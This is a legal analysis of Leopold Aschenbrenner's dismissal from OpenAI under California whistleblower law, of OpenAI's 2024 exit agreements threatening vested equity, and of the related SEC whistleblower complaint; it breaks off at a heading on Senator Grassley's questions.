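Aschenbrenner gave his version to Patel. In 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, he spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. The document still had a link to internal slides, but the outsiders could not open it. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the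 company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon for the team.

He said OpenAI also gave two lesser reasons. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also disliked how he engaged on policy, citing his conversations with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project.

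By his account, the company also told him that the warning he had earlier received over the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI has said publicly that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". An OpenAI spokesperson also disputed his claims about the circumstances of his departure, according to Goldman's 2025 profile of Aschenbrenner in Fortune. OpenAI has not published its own account of the dismissal meeting.

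### The two steps of section 1102.6

Employers often have more than one reason for firing someone. California Labor Code section 1102.6, which the legislature added in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, sets the burdens of proof for such firings in section 1102.5 cases. Some courts overlooked it for almost two decades, until the state supreme court corrected them in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022).

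Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. (His case is unrelated to *Lawson v. FMR*, the federal decision on contractors.) By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but kept him as Lawson's supervisor. Lawson was missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him some months later.

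A federal trial court threw out his claim. It used a test from discrimination law, under which the employee must show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. Lawson could not show that, since his sales figures really were poor. But he did not have to, as Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), writing for a unanimous court. Section 1102.6 sets out a different test with two steps:

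1. The employee must prove that his protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. A contributing factor is anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome", so he can succeed even if the employer had good reasons too.
2. The employer must then prove that it would have done the same thing "for legitimate, independent reasons" if he had never made the report. The standard is clear and convincing evidence, which means that the employer's version must be highly probable and not merely more likely than not.

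The same two steps apply when an employer asks a judge to dismiss the case before trial. PPG warned that this would let too many weak claims reach a jury. Kruger answered that the legislature had chosen the standard and that PPG should raise its objection with lawmakers.

### Did the memo contribute to the firing?

Aschenbrenner's best evidence is his own testimony about what OpenAI told him when it fired him. The rule against hearsay would probably not exclude it, because what a company's authorised representatives say on its behalf can generally be used as evidence against it. If a jury believed him, he would very likely succeed at the first step.

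OpenAI could point out that, when Patel pressed him, Aschenbrenner said the company had cited the warning and not the memo. This matters because Kruger accepted that the employee must prove an intent to retaliate. The people who fired him in April 2024 may not have resented the memo, and may have seen only a second offence by someone with a warning on his file. But if the law protected the memo, OpenAI could not lawfully count it as a first offence. A California appeals court held in *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004) that an employer may be liable even if the manager who makes the final decision does not know that the people who started the process meant to retaliate.

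The company might also say that it had warned him about his undiplomatic manner rather than the disclosure. The text of the warning would probably settle this. If the company objected there to his going to the board, it was warning him about the disclosure itself.

If the jury doubted his account of the meeting, he would need human resources' notes from it, drafts of the dismissal letter, and messages among the executives who approved the firing. Some of these may be hard to get, because a lawyer conducted the interview that preceded the firing and OpenAI could therefore claim legal privilege over parts of the investigation. It might have to waive that privilege if it relied on the investigation in its defence.

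The order of events in that investigation would also matter. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI went through all his digital files and "that's when they found the leak". If so, something other than the leak prompted the search, and OpenAI has not said what. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* concluded that, by his account, the company seemed to be looking for a reason to fire him. There are innocent explanations, such as a wider inquiry into leaks that also caught Izmailov.

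### Would OpenAI have fired him anyway?

For the second step, OpenAI needs a lawful reason for the firing, and it has one because Aschenbrenner sent out the document. Sending it was not a protected report. The three researchers who received it were not a government agency, had no authority over him, and were not colleagues with power to correct a violation. He was also asking for comments on his ideas, not telling them about a violation. Trade-secret immunity would not have helped him either, since he was not reporting to an official or a lawyer. Under employment at will, OpenAI could have fired him for sending the document even if it was harmless.

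But the company has to prove that it *would* have fired him for this, not just that it could have. The remark he attributes to OpenAI hurts its case even more here than at the first step. If OpenAI fired him rather than warning him because he had already been warned about the memo, then without the memo he would have received a warning and kept his job. The remark is close to a concession on the second step, and OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that nobody said it, or that it did not mean what it seems to mean.

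The most useful other evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who also shared safety ideas with outsiders but had not sent the board a memo. If staff did this often, as Aschenbrenner says, and nobody was fired for it, OpenAI's defence looks weak. Izmailov could be the company's best example. If he shared something comparable and was fired despite never having complained about security, OpenAI could say that it fires people for leaks. The public record does not show whether any of this is true.

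A court might also let the jury hear about later dismissals. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. But a judge could easily decide that a dispute two and a half years later, probably with different facts, proves little about why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner.

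Aschenbrenner's personality would certainly come up. One current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to anger his superiors "to a degree I found alarming". But OpenAI had promoted him a few months before firing him, and he says Sutskever supported the promotion and said the company was lucky to have him. Lawson's employer had bad sales figures to show a jury, but no similar evidence of poor work by Aschenbrenner has emerged.

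OpenAI would also quote Aschenbrenner's interview, in which he said that the company had "no obligation to keep me on staff" and could reasonably have parted ways with him over their differences. The quote would help OpenAI less than it seems to, because he was describing a conversation that, by his account, never took place.

OpenAI would be safer relying on the document alone than also citing its complaint about Aschenbrenner's policy conversations. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' summary, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or coerce them into following a political line. He could argue that punishing him for his views on the government's role in AI breaks those rules and so is not a "legitimate" reason. A court would probably answer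 that a company may decide who discusses its business with outsiders.

An employer that succeeds at this second step pays nothing. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a jury found that a sheriff's deputy had made a protected report and that it had contributed to his punishment, but also that the county would have taken the same action anyway. The trial judge still awarded him $400,000 in attorney's fees and about $52,000 in costs, but the California Court of Appeal reversed both awards. A 2024 decision, *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, had already held that the defence rules out even a formal declaration that the employer broke the law.

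Based on the published accounts, Aschenbrenner would have a good chance at both steps if a jury believed him about the dismissal meeting, and a poor chance if it did not. Either way, causation is a stronger part of his case than the subject of the memo.

### The 90-day presumption and the gap before the firing

Since 1 January 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) has made it easier for some employees to prove why they were punished. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activity, the law presumes that the employee's claim is valid until the employer rebuts it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) gives the example of a worker whose employer catches him stealing the day after he complains. He would benefit from the presumption, but the employer could easily rebut it.

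As enacted, the bill amended three sections but placed the presumption in only two: section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation for using Labor Code rights, and section 1197.5, on equal pay. In the third, section 1102.5, it changed the $10,000 penalty, which now goes to the employee instead of the state. Lawyers have described the presumption's reach in different ways. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023), for example, lists section 1102.5 among the sections that carry it, contrary to the enacted text.

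A whistleblower may still be able to use the presumption through section 98.6. That section also forbids retaliation for conduct described in the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5, and the law firm LCW reads it as covering some whistleblowing. That reading fits the statute's wording, so a careful lawyer would plead both section 98.6 and section 1102.5.

The 90-day period would not have covered Aschenbrenner's memo. He wrote to the board in 2023, and for a firing in April 2024 the period begins in January 2024 at the earliest. He told Patel that he raised security repeatedly. A protected complaint in February or March 2024 would fall within the period, but he has not given dates for the times he raised it.

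Without the presumption, a long gap weakens the inference that one event caused the other. Employers' groups that opposed the bill cited a 2001 US Supreme Court decision, *Clark County School District v. Breeden*, which referred to cases where three months was too long to suggest a cause. They also cited cases in which a raise or promotion between the two events weakened the inference. Transformer put the gap between the warning and the firing at several months, and the promotion may have come during it. If Aschenbrenner had only the dates as evidence, he would probably lose. But his account explains the gap, because a formal warning can stay in a personnel file for months and count against an employee only when something else goes wrong.

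### The loyalty questions and the staff letter

Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI fired him, a lawyer asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been "up to" when the board removed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, despite what he called pressure to do so. He thought the directors probably should resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board.

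No general law protects employees from being fired for taking a side in a boardroom fight. The National Labor Relations Act might apply, because it protects employees who refrain from group action as well as those who join it. An employee can refrain alone, so it would not matter that Aschenbrenner had few allies.

The right to refrain covers only activity that the Act protects, so Aschenbrenner would have to argue that the letter he refused to sign was a labor protest. The labor board and the courts have sometimes protected employees who protest the choice of a manager, mainly when that manager directly affects their daily work. They have been more reluctant when the dispute is about who runs the company. The letter was mostly about control of OpenAI, and a tribunal would probably treat it that way, although staff also had money at stake because a planned sale of employee shares was in doubt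 while Altman was out.

The question about the team's loyalty raises a separate issue, because an employer can violate the Act by coercively questioning employees about protected group activity. The superalignment team may have had a shared grievance, since OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team's work and, according to Aschenbrenner, did not keep the promise. The question would look more like a violation if colleagues had complained together that they lacked the resources to do their jobs, but Aschenbrenner has not said that they did.

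OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not cover him. It excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who shape and carry out company policy. The New York Times report in The Star called Aschenbrenner a "technical program manager", while The Information called him a researcher. Neither title settles whether he was excluded. A program manager may coordinate a project without any power over the people on it, and the company has the burden of proving that an employee was a supervisor. Aschenbrenner had urged OpenAI to improve its security and received a warning, which does not suggest that he made company policy. The Act probably covered him, but his claim would still be weak.

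### Deadlines and remedies

Only the month of the firing is public, so the dates below are based on the last possible day, 30 April 2024. If the firing was earlier, each deadline was earlier too.

| Route | Time limit | Last day to file | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act charge | Six months | 30 October 2024 | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to OSHA | 180 days | 28 October 2024 (the 180th day was a Sunday) | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal fees |
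| Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | One year | 30 April 2025 | Reinstatement, lost wages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Public policy claim in court | Two years | 30 April 2026 | Lost earnings, damages for distress, sometimes punitive damages |
| Section 1102.5 suit in court | Three years, but generally one for the penalty | 30 April 2027 (penalty: 30 April 2025) | Damages, legal fees |
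| Dodd-Frank suit | Three or six years, depending on how a court reads the statute | 30 April 2027 or 30 April 2030 | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |

Sarbanes-Oxley was never a realistic route for Aschenbrenner because OpenAI was privately held, and neither was Dodd-Frank, because he has never said he went to the SEC before the firing. Filing a complaint with the Labor Commissioner's office is free, but the bill's author told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that just over 90 percent of retaliation complaints to the office were dismissed.

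The largest sum in a suit would probably be his equity. He told Patel it was worth close to a million dollars and OpenAI fired him just before it vested. The company still offered him the equity if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. OpenAI would say he gave it up voluntarily. He could answer that he would have earned it without signing anything if the company had not fired him. The stake would have grown, since investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025.

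His claim for lost salary is much weaker, because courts normally deduct what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. He started a hedge fund within about two months, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to have to compensate him for that loss.

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have sued over the firing, although a complaint to an agency or a private settlement could have stayed confidential. As of December 2026, his only realistic remaining option was a suit for damages under section 1102.5, which he had less than five months to file.

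## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, May 2024

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI offered him equity he had not yet earned in return for signing an exit agreement, a contract for departing employees. Most people who left the company held vested equity, which they had already earned, and OpenAI told them they could lose it unless they signed.

The terms became public in the week that Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned. On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that a secret agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Vox published the documents five days later.

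### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit participation units, which give the holder a share of any future profits. Business Insider put the usual package at a $300,000 salary and about $500,000 a year in units. A quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Holders could sell units only in a tender offer, when OpenAI let investors buy them from staff.

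Employees held the units through two linked holding companies. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Altman signed that April, gave a departing employee 60 days to deliver "a general release of claims". A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. If the employee missed the deadline, the company would cancel all her units, including vested ones, effective the day she left.

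Someone who read that clause on joining would have expected to give up her legal claims against the company. The General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers had 25 paragraphs and went much further. Paragraph 14, a non-disparagement clause, was a promise not to criticise the company. It covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if the speaker made them in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date and no exception for true statements.

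Paragraph 10 required a departing employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". She could tell only her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. Paragraph 12 barred her from disclosing proprietary information, which included staffing, policies and "philosophies". If she broke these promises, paragraph 11 let OpenAI take back her units and recover its damages and legal fees.

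In return, paragraph 1 let her keep the units she had already vested. OpenAI offered no severance pay or other money.

The release lapsed if she did not sign within seven days, although the holding-company agreement allowed 60 days. Vox found the seven-day deadline in two cases. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Fallout* that the company did extend the deadline when people pressed it.

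One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", so he could keep his units but not sell them. The holding-company agreement let the company choose who took part in these sales and buy out a former employee at "Fair Market Value" at any time. According to Mowshowitz, the official fair market value was zero, in which case a forced purchase would have had almost the same effect as cancellation.

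### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In a statement on 4 June, which the blogger TheZvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI #8*, he said the paperwork and his messages with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

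The TIME article *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at about $2 million. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign the exit agreement spared him only the new obligations, and he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Kokotajlo believed he had given up his vested equity, which was a reasonable conclusion from the documents. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested units, which would mean he kept his.

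### What OpenAI said and what it withdrew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so "if people do not sign a release or nondisparagement agreement". When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered that the "statement reflects reality".

Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took responsibility for the delay in catching it.

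The signatures make it harder to accept that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the clauses threatening vested equity. Kwon's name is on the exit letter that told departing employees they had to sign to keep their units, and Altman signed the holding-company agreement three times. Executives sometimes sign long contracts without reading them closely, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into that agreement without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

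On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had one. Mowshowitz guessed that a few senior leavers had negotiated them.

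He also doubted that the memo was binding, because former employees gave nothing in return and because, as he read it, OpenAI said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the clauses. The first objection is weak in California, where the Civil Code lets a creditor release an obligation in writing without receiving anything for it. The second is stronger, because stating an intention not to enforce a clause does not quite release anyone from it. But an arbitrator would be reluctant to let OpenAI punish someone who had relied on the memo when speaking out.

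The memo did not cover share sales. In late May a former employee asked the company whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). OpenAI had told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked. But CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that in at least two offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of units, compared with $10 million for current employees.

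In June OpenAI promised to treat the two groups equally and withdrew the forced-purchase provision. Fortune (2024) confirmed in December that the company had loosened its rules. Former staff still depend on the company to hold a sale. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he worried about what would happen to his locked-up equity, which he called a "huge proportion of my net worth."

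### Why retaliation law fits badly

Most of the people who received OpenAI's exit documents had not made a report that retaliation law would protect. They were leaving because they had found another job, were tired, or disagreed with the company's direction. OpenAI gave all departing employees the same terms, and they would have had to sign whether or not they had complained about a crime.

A departing employee could invoke the "may disclose" wording of section 1102.5(b) and argue that the whole purpose of the exit terms was to prevent disclosures. But the statute requires the employer to have believed that this particular employee might disclose information pointing to illegal conduct. It is not clear that a company that silences everyone, mainly to avoid embarrassment, has formed that belief.

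But if OpenAI cancelled someone's units after she reported a suspected crime to the government, that would at least look like retaliation, though a court would have to decide how far the section protects people who have already left. Since OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units, the better question is whether the exit terms themselves were lawful.

### Section 12964.5 of the Government Code

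Section 12964.5, part of California's law against workplace discrimination, is the state provision that most directly addresses exit agreements like OpenAI's. It originally dealt with documents employers demanded in exchange for a raise, a bonus or a job, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained when the legislature was considering an amendment. The amended version has applied to separation agreements since January 2022, so it covered the releases OpenAI was using in 2024.

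The statute bars an exit agreement from stopping a former employee from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Unlike section 1102.5, it does not limit whom she can tell, so she may tell a newspaper. But it only removes the contractual ban, and does not forbid the company to retaliate against her for the disclosure.

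The reach of "in the workplace" is less certain. Wage theft plainly qualifies. A false statement to customers about a model's safety is unlawful, and employees presumably made it at work. OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant to cover only the treatment of staff, though the broad definition favours the employee.

A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about workplace conditions must also include a prescribed statement, or one close to it, that the employee may discuss harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful" (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025).

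Nothing in the 25 paragraphs of OpenAI's release informed employees that they were free to tell the public about fraud, for example. Paragraph 5 allowed reports to government agencies, paragraph 10 allowed disclosures about sexual harassment or abuse, and paragraph 14 preserved labor rights that employees cannot waive.

This omission may matter more than the ban itself. Under the statute, a provision that breaks these rules is unenforceable. If that provision is the whole non-disparagement clause, OpenAI also lost the power to stop lawful criticism by leaving out one sentence. OpenAI would answer that a court should strike only the part that silences reports of illegality, and would cite paragraph 18, which keeps the rest of the agreement in force if any part is invalid. The employee has the better reading of the text, because a legislature that prescribes exact wording presumably wants employers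 to use it. But some judges would hesitate to void the whole clause over a missing sentence.

The California Government Code also requires the employer to tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer and to give her a reasonable period of "not less than five business days" to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline included five weekdays, so it just met the minimum unless one of them was a public holiday. But the period must also be reasonable, and a week seems short for a contract that could cost someone millions of dollars. OpenAI had told two people who asked for longer that it needed their signatures. Federal law, by comparison, gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days before they can validly waive age-discrimination claims. The release did record that the employee "has been advised to consult with legal counsel", which probably satisfied the notice requirement.

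Under the statute, an exit agreement may still include a general release of claims, according to Seyfarth, so OpenAI could lawfully ask departing employees not to sue. An employer may also protect trade secrets and confidential information "unrelated to unlawful acts in the workplace", according to a California Civil Rights Department (2022) fact sheet, and that includes most of what a safety researcher knows.

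### Labor Code sections 1102.5(a) and 206.5

Section 1102.5(a) bars employers from adopting or enforcing any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations to the government or to the appropriate people inside the company. In one letter, OpenAI told a departing employee to sign "as required by company policy", which weakens any argument it might make that an individual contract is not a policy.

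Section 1102.5(a) does little against these terms, because paragraph 5 expressly let a departing employee file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information. The employee did waive any payment from a claim an agency brought on her behalf, and a complaint to the SEC under Rule 21F-17 later cited that waiver. But section 1102.5(a) has no rule about payments, and it does not protect statements to the press.

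Section 206.5, which covers wages, could have been far more damaging to OpenAI. An employer may not require a worker to release a claim to wages that are due unless it has already paid them. A release that breaks this rule is void, and demanding one is a misdemeanor. The section exists because an employer can withhold a worker's final pay to pressure her into signing a release. OpenAI was using departing employees' equity units in much the same way, but the section would apply only if those units counted as wages.

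California's Labor Code defines wages as all amounts for labor, however calculated. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state Supreme Court applied the wage laws to restricted stock, but the employee lost because he had resigned before his shares vested and so had not earned them. OpenAI employees who left with vested units had already completed the service required for vesting.

OpenAI could cite *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that stock options are not wages under California law because they are rights to buy shares, not "amounts". It could also point to the warning on the first page of the holding-company agreement that its units might never pay out. But the units seem more like shares than options, since a departing employee already owned hers and had nothing left to buy. They also made up most of her pay.

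A cleverer defence is that the release was a condition of earning the units, because employees had agreed to it when they accepted the grant. *Schachter* does let employers set conditions. Delaware law, under which OpenAI set up the holding companies, is even more favourable to employers. In January 2024 the state's supreme court, in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, allowed a partnership to withhold money from former partners who joined competitors. But section 206.5 would be useless if an employer could avoid it by making the forbidden release a condition of the pay. California also doesn't let employees sign away its wage protections. Arguing that it had already "paid" the units when they vested wouldn't help OpenAI much either, because section 221 of the same code forbids employers to take back wages they have paid.

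On balance the employee has the stronger argument, but it depends on whether profit units count as wages, which California courts have not clearly settled. The argument would also protect her equity more surely than her speech, because section 206.5 voids a release of wage claims, and a promise not to criticise the company is not a release. But if OpenAI could not lawfully take the units, few people would have had any reason to make that promise.

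### What did the leaver get in return?

A contract requires consideration, meaning each side must give or promise something, and a promise to do what one already owes generally does not count. The forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued on this ground, with two caveats, that the agreement was "completely unenforceable". Its author had read press reports but not the contracts.

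The documents support much of that argument. When employees accepted their units, they agreed to sign a release of claims when they left, and OpenAI agreed that they would then keep their vested units. The General Release also required them to stay silent, but in return OpenAI promised only the units it had already agreed they could keep.

OpenAI has three replies. The first is that employees had arguably agreed in advance to whatever terms it put in front of them, because the holding-company agreement required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". This reads the phrase too broadly. The power to settle the wording of a release of claims does not obviously include the power to add a lifelong ban on criticism, and a company has to use its contractual discretion in good faith.

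The second reply is technical and rather stronger. Under paragraph 20, both sides agreed to take their disputes to private arbitration instead of court. OpenAI therefore gave up something, though not much, and courts do not usually ask whether a bargain was fair. An arbitrator who wanted to uphold the release could do so on this basis.

The third reply applies only to the later documents, which threatened to shut departing employees out of share sales. OpenAI had never promised anyone a place in a tender offer, so it could offer one as something new in exchange for silence. The changed threat also made section 206.5 harder to use, because OpenAI was no longer taking the units away. An employee would have to argue that OpenAI was using its discretion in bad faith, or that the pressure amounted to economic duress. California courts recognise duress where one party withholds money it knows it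 owes until the other gives in, but OpenAI did not clearly owe anyone a chance to sell.

Mutual non-disparagement clauses are easier to enforce because the company's promise not to criticise a former employee gives her something of value. The former employees whom OpenAI declined to release on 23 May had mutual clauses, so they had the weakest argument that the clauses lacked consideration.

### McLaren Macomb and the labor board

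In June 2020 a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, permanently laid off 11 workers and offered them severance pay if they signed an agreement not to disparage the hospital or reveal the agreement's terms. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the hospital had broken the law by offering the agreement, whether or not anyone signed it. The board reasoned that such terms discourage workers from discussing their working conditions with each other, a union or the board. The decision overturned two 2020 rulings that were much easier on employers.

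When OpenAI sent out its releases, the National Labor Relations Board's 2023 McLaren Macomb decision was in force. It barred employers from offering severance agreements that required workers to broadly give up their rights under the National Labor Relations Act. Paragraph 10 of OpenAI's release barred departing employees from telling former colleagues what they had signed, and paragraph 14 barred them from criticising the company's treatment of staff. OpenAI could have pointed to its carve-out for "protected concerted activity", which applied "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement". But the board has often given little weight to disclaimers that a worker would need a lawyer to understand, and this one left workers to work out which rights they could waive. In 2024 the board would probably have found the offer unlawful, at least for staff who were not supervisors.

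The decision has since lost some of its force. In September 2024 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order against the hospital but did not decide whether the board was right to abandon its 2020 rulings. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew his predecessor's guidance, which had interpreted the decision broadly. Only the board or a court can overturn the decision, but the general counsel decides which cases to prosecute. In any case, an employee who received a release on 29 April 2024, the latest date Mowshowitz gives for one, had only until the end of October 2024 to file a charge.

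### A researcher with $1 million in units

Suppose that a safety researcher resigned from OpenAI at the start of April 2024 with vested units worth $1 million. She signed the release within the week, and now, before the memo of 23 May, she wants to say publicly that the company underfunded its safety work. (She is invented, and the answers are estimates.)

| What she says | Does the release bar it? | Law most likely to help | Estimate |
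|---|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI spends too little on safety." | Yes, as disparagement | Section 12964.5 (missing wording); lack of consideration | Probably free, on technical grounds |
| "It promised us a fifth of its computing power and broke the promise." | Yes, as disparagement and perhaps as proprietary information | Section 12964.5, if she reasonably believes this was unlawful | Probably free, without internal figures |
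| "My team protested together that we could not do our jobs." | On its face, though the labor carve-out may apply | National Labor Relations Act, unless she was a supervisor | Probably free |
| The same facts, told to a government agency as a suspected violation | No | Section 1102.5(a) | Free |
| "OpenAI made me promise never to criticise it." | Yes, under the secrecy clause | Section 12964.5; *McLaren Macomb* | Probably free |
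| Exact staff numbers, chip allocations and research methods | Yes, as proprietary information | None, unless they show unlawful conduct | Barred |

She most wants to make the first statement, but no law protects it on the basis of its content, because a company may lawfully spend as little on safety research as it likes. She is free to criticise that choice only if OpenAI's contract was defective. A better-drafted clause, with the required sentence and $5,000 of severance pay, might well have prevented her from doing so.

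The second statement has a stronger basis, because OpenAI had announced the 20 percent commitment publicly and used it to recruit. California's Labor Code forbids employers from using knowingly false statements about the work to persuade people to move for a job. If she had moved to San Francisco because of that promise, she could reasonably suspect a violation, provided she had grounds to think OpenAI never meant to keep it. If OpenAI changed its plans later, breaking the promise may not have been unlawful, and she would again have to rely on the missing wording.

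Her most convincing evidence for either statement would be how many chips the team asked for and how many it got. Those figures are confidential, and the agreement she signed on joining protects them even if the whole exit release is void. Section 12964.5 would let her disclose them only as information about unlawful conduct.

If she had refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, she could have made the first statement without needing a legal argument. The dispute would then have been about her units. She could have offered OpenAI a plain release of claims within the 60 days and relied on section 206.5 if OpenAI refused it, which would have given her a fair chance of keeping the $1 million.

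Suppose a former employee has signed the agreement, and her lawyer thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the non-disparagement clause would be found unenforceable. If she criticizes the company in a newspaper, she still faces a 15 percent chance of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $150,000 before legal fees. The release also requires the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. She would have to argue the case in private arbitration, so a win would set no precedent for other departing employees.

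## The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024

In June 2024 one or more OpenAI insiders asked the SEC to challenge the company's exit terms. A regulator can do this without risking anyone's equity, while an employee who challenged the terms on her own had to risk hers and argue her case in private.

The whistleblowers have stayed anonymous and their complaint is confidential. Its substance is known from a seven-page letter their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent on 1 July to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. The press got the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

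### What the whistleblowers alleged and asked for

Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarised the letter in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It lists four terms in OpenAI's agreements that the whistleblowers consider illegal. The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for telling the SEC about securities violations. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements secret and waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers. According to Nicodemus, in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, the whistleblowers also alleged that staff had to tell OpenAI about their communications with regulators.

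Kohn told The Washington Post that the agreements also threatened staff with prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to the government, even though federal law grants immunity for confidential reports of that kind.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, including those with investors. They also wanted it to fine the company for each improper agreement, require it to tell all past and current staff that they could report violations to the SEC, and direct it to undo the "chilling effect" of its past practices. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) added that the complaint sought an investigation of any misconduct the agreements might have hidden. Kohn thought the agreements might also violate federal obstruction of justice law. That claim seems weak on the public facts, because the crime the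 letter cites requires someone to intentionally harm a person for giving truthful information to law enforcement, and nobody has publicly described such a case at OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement did not mention the consent requirement or the waiver of awards.

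### Senator Grassley's three questions

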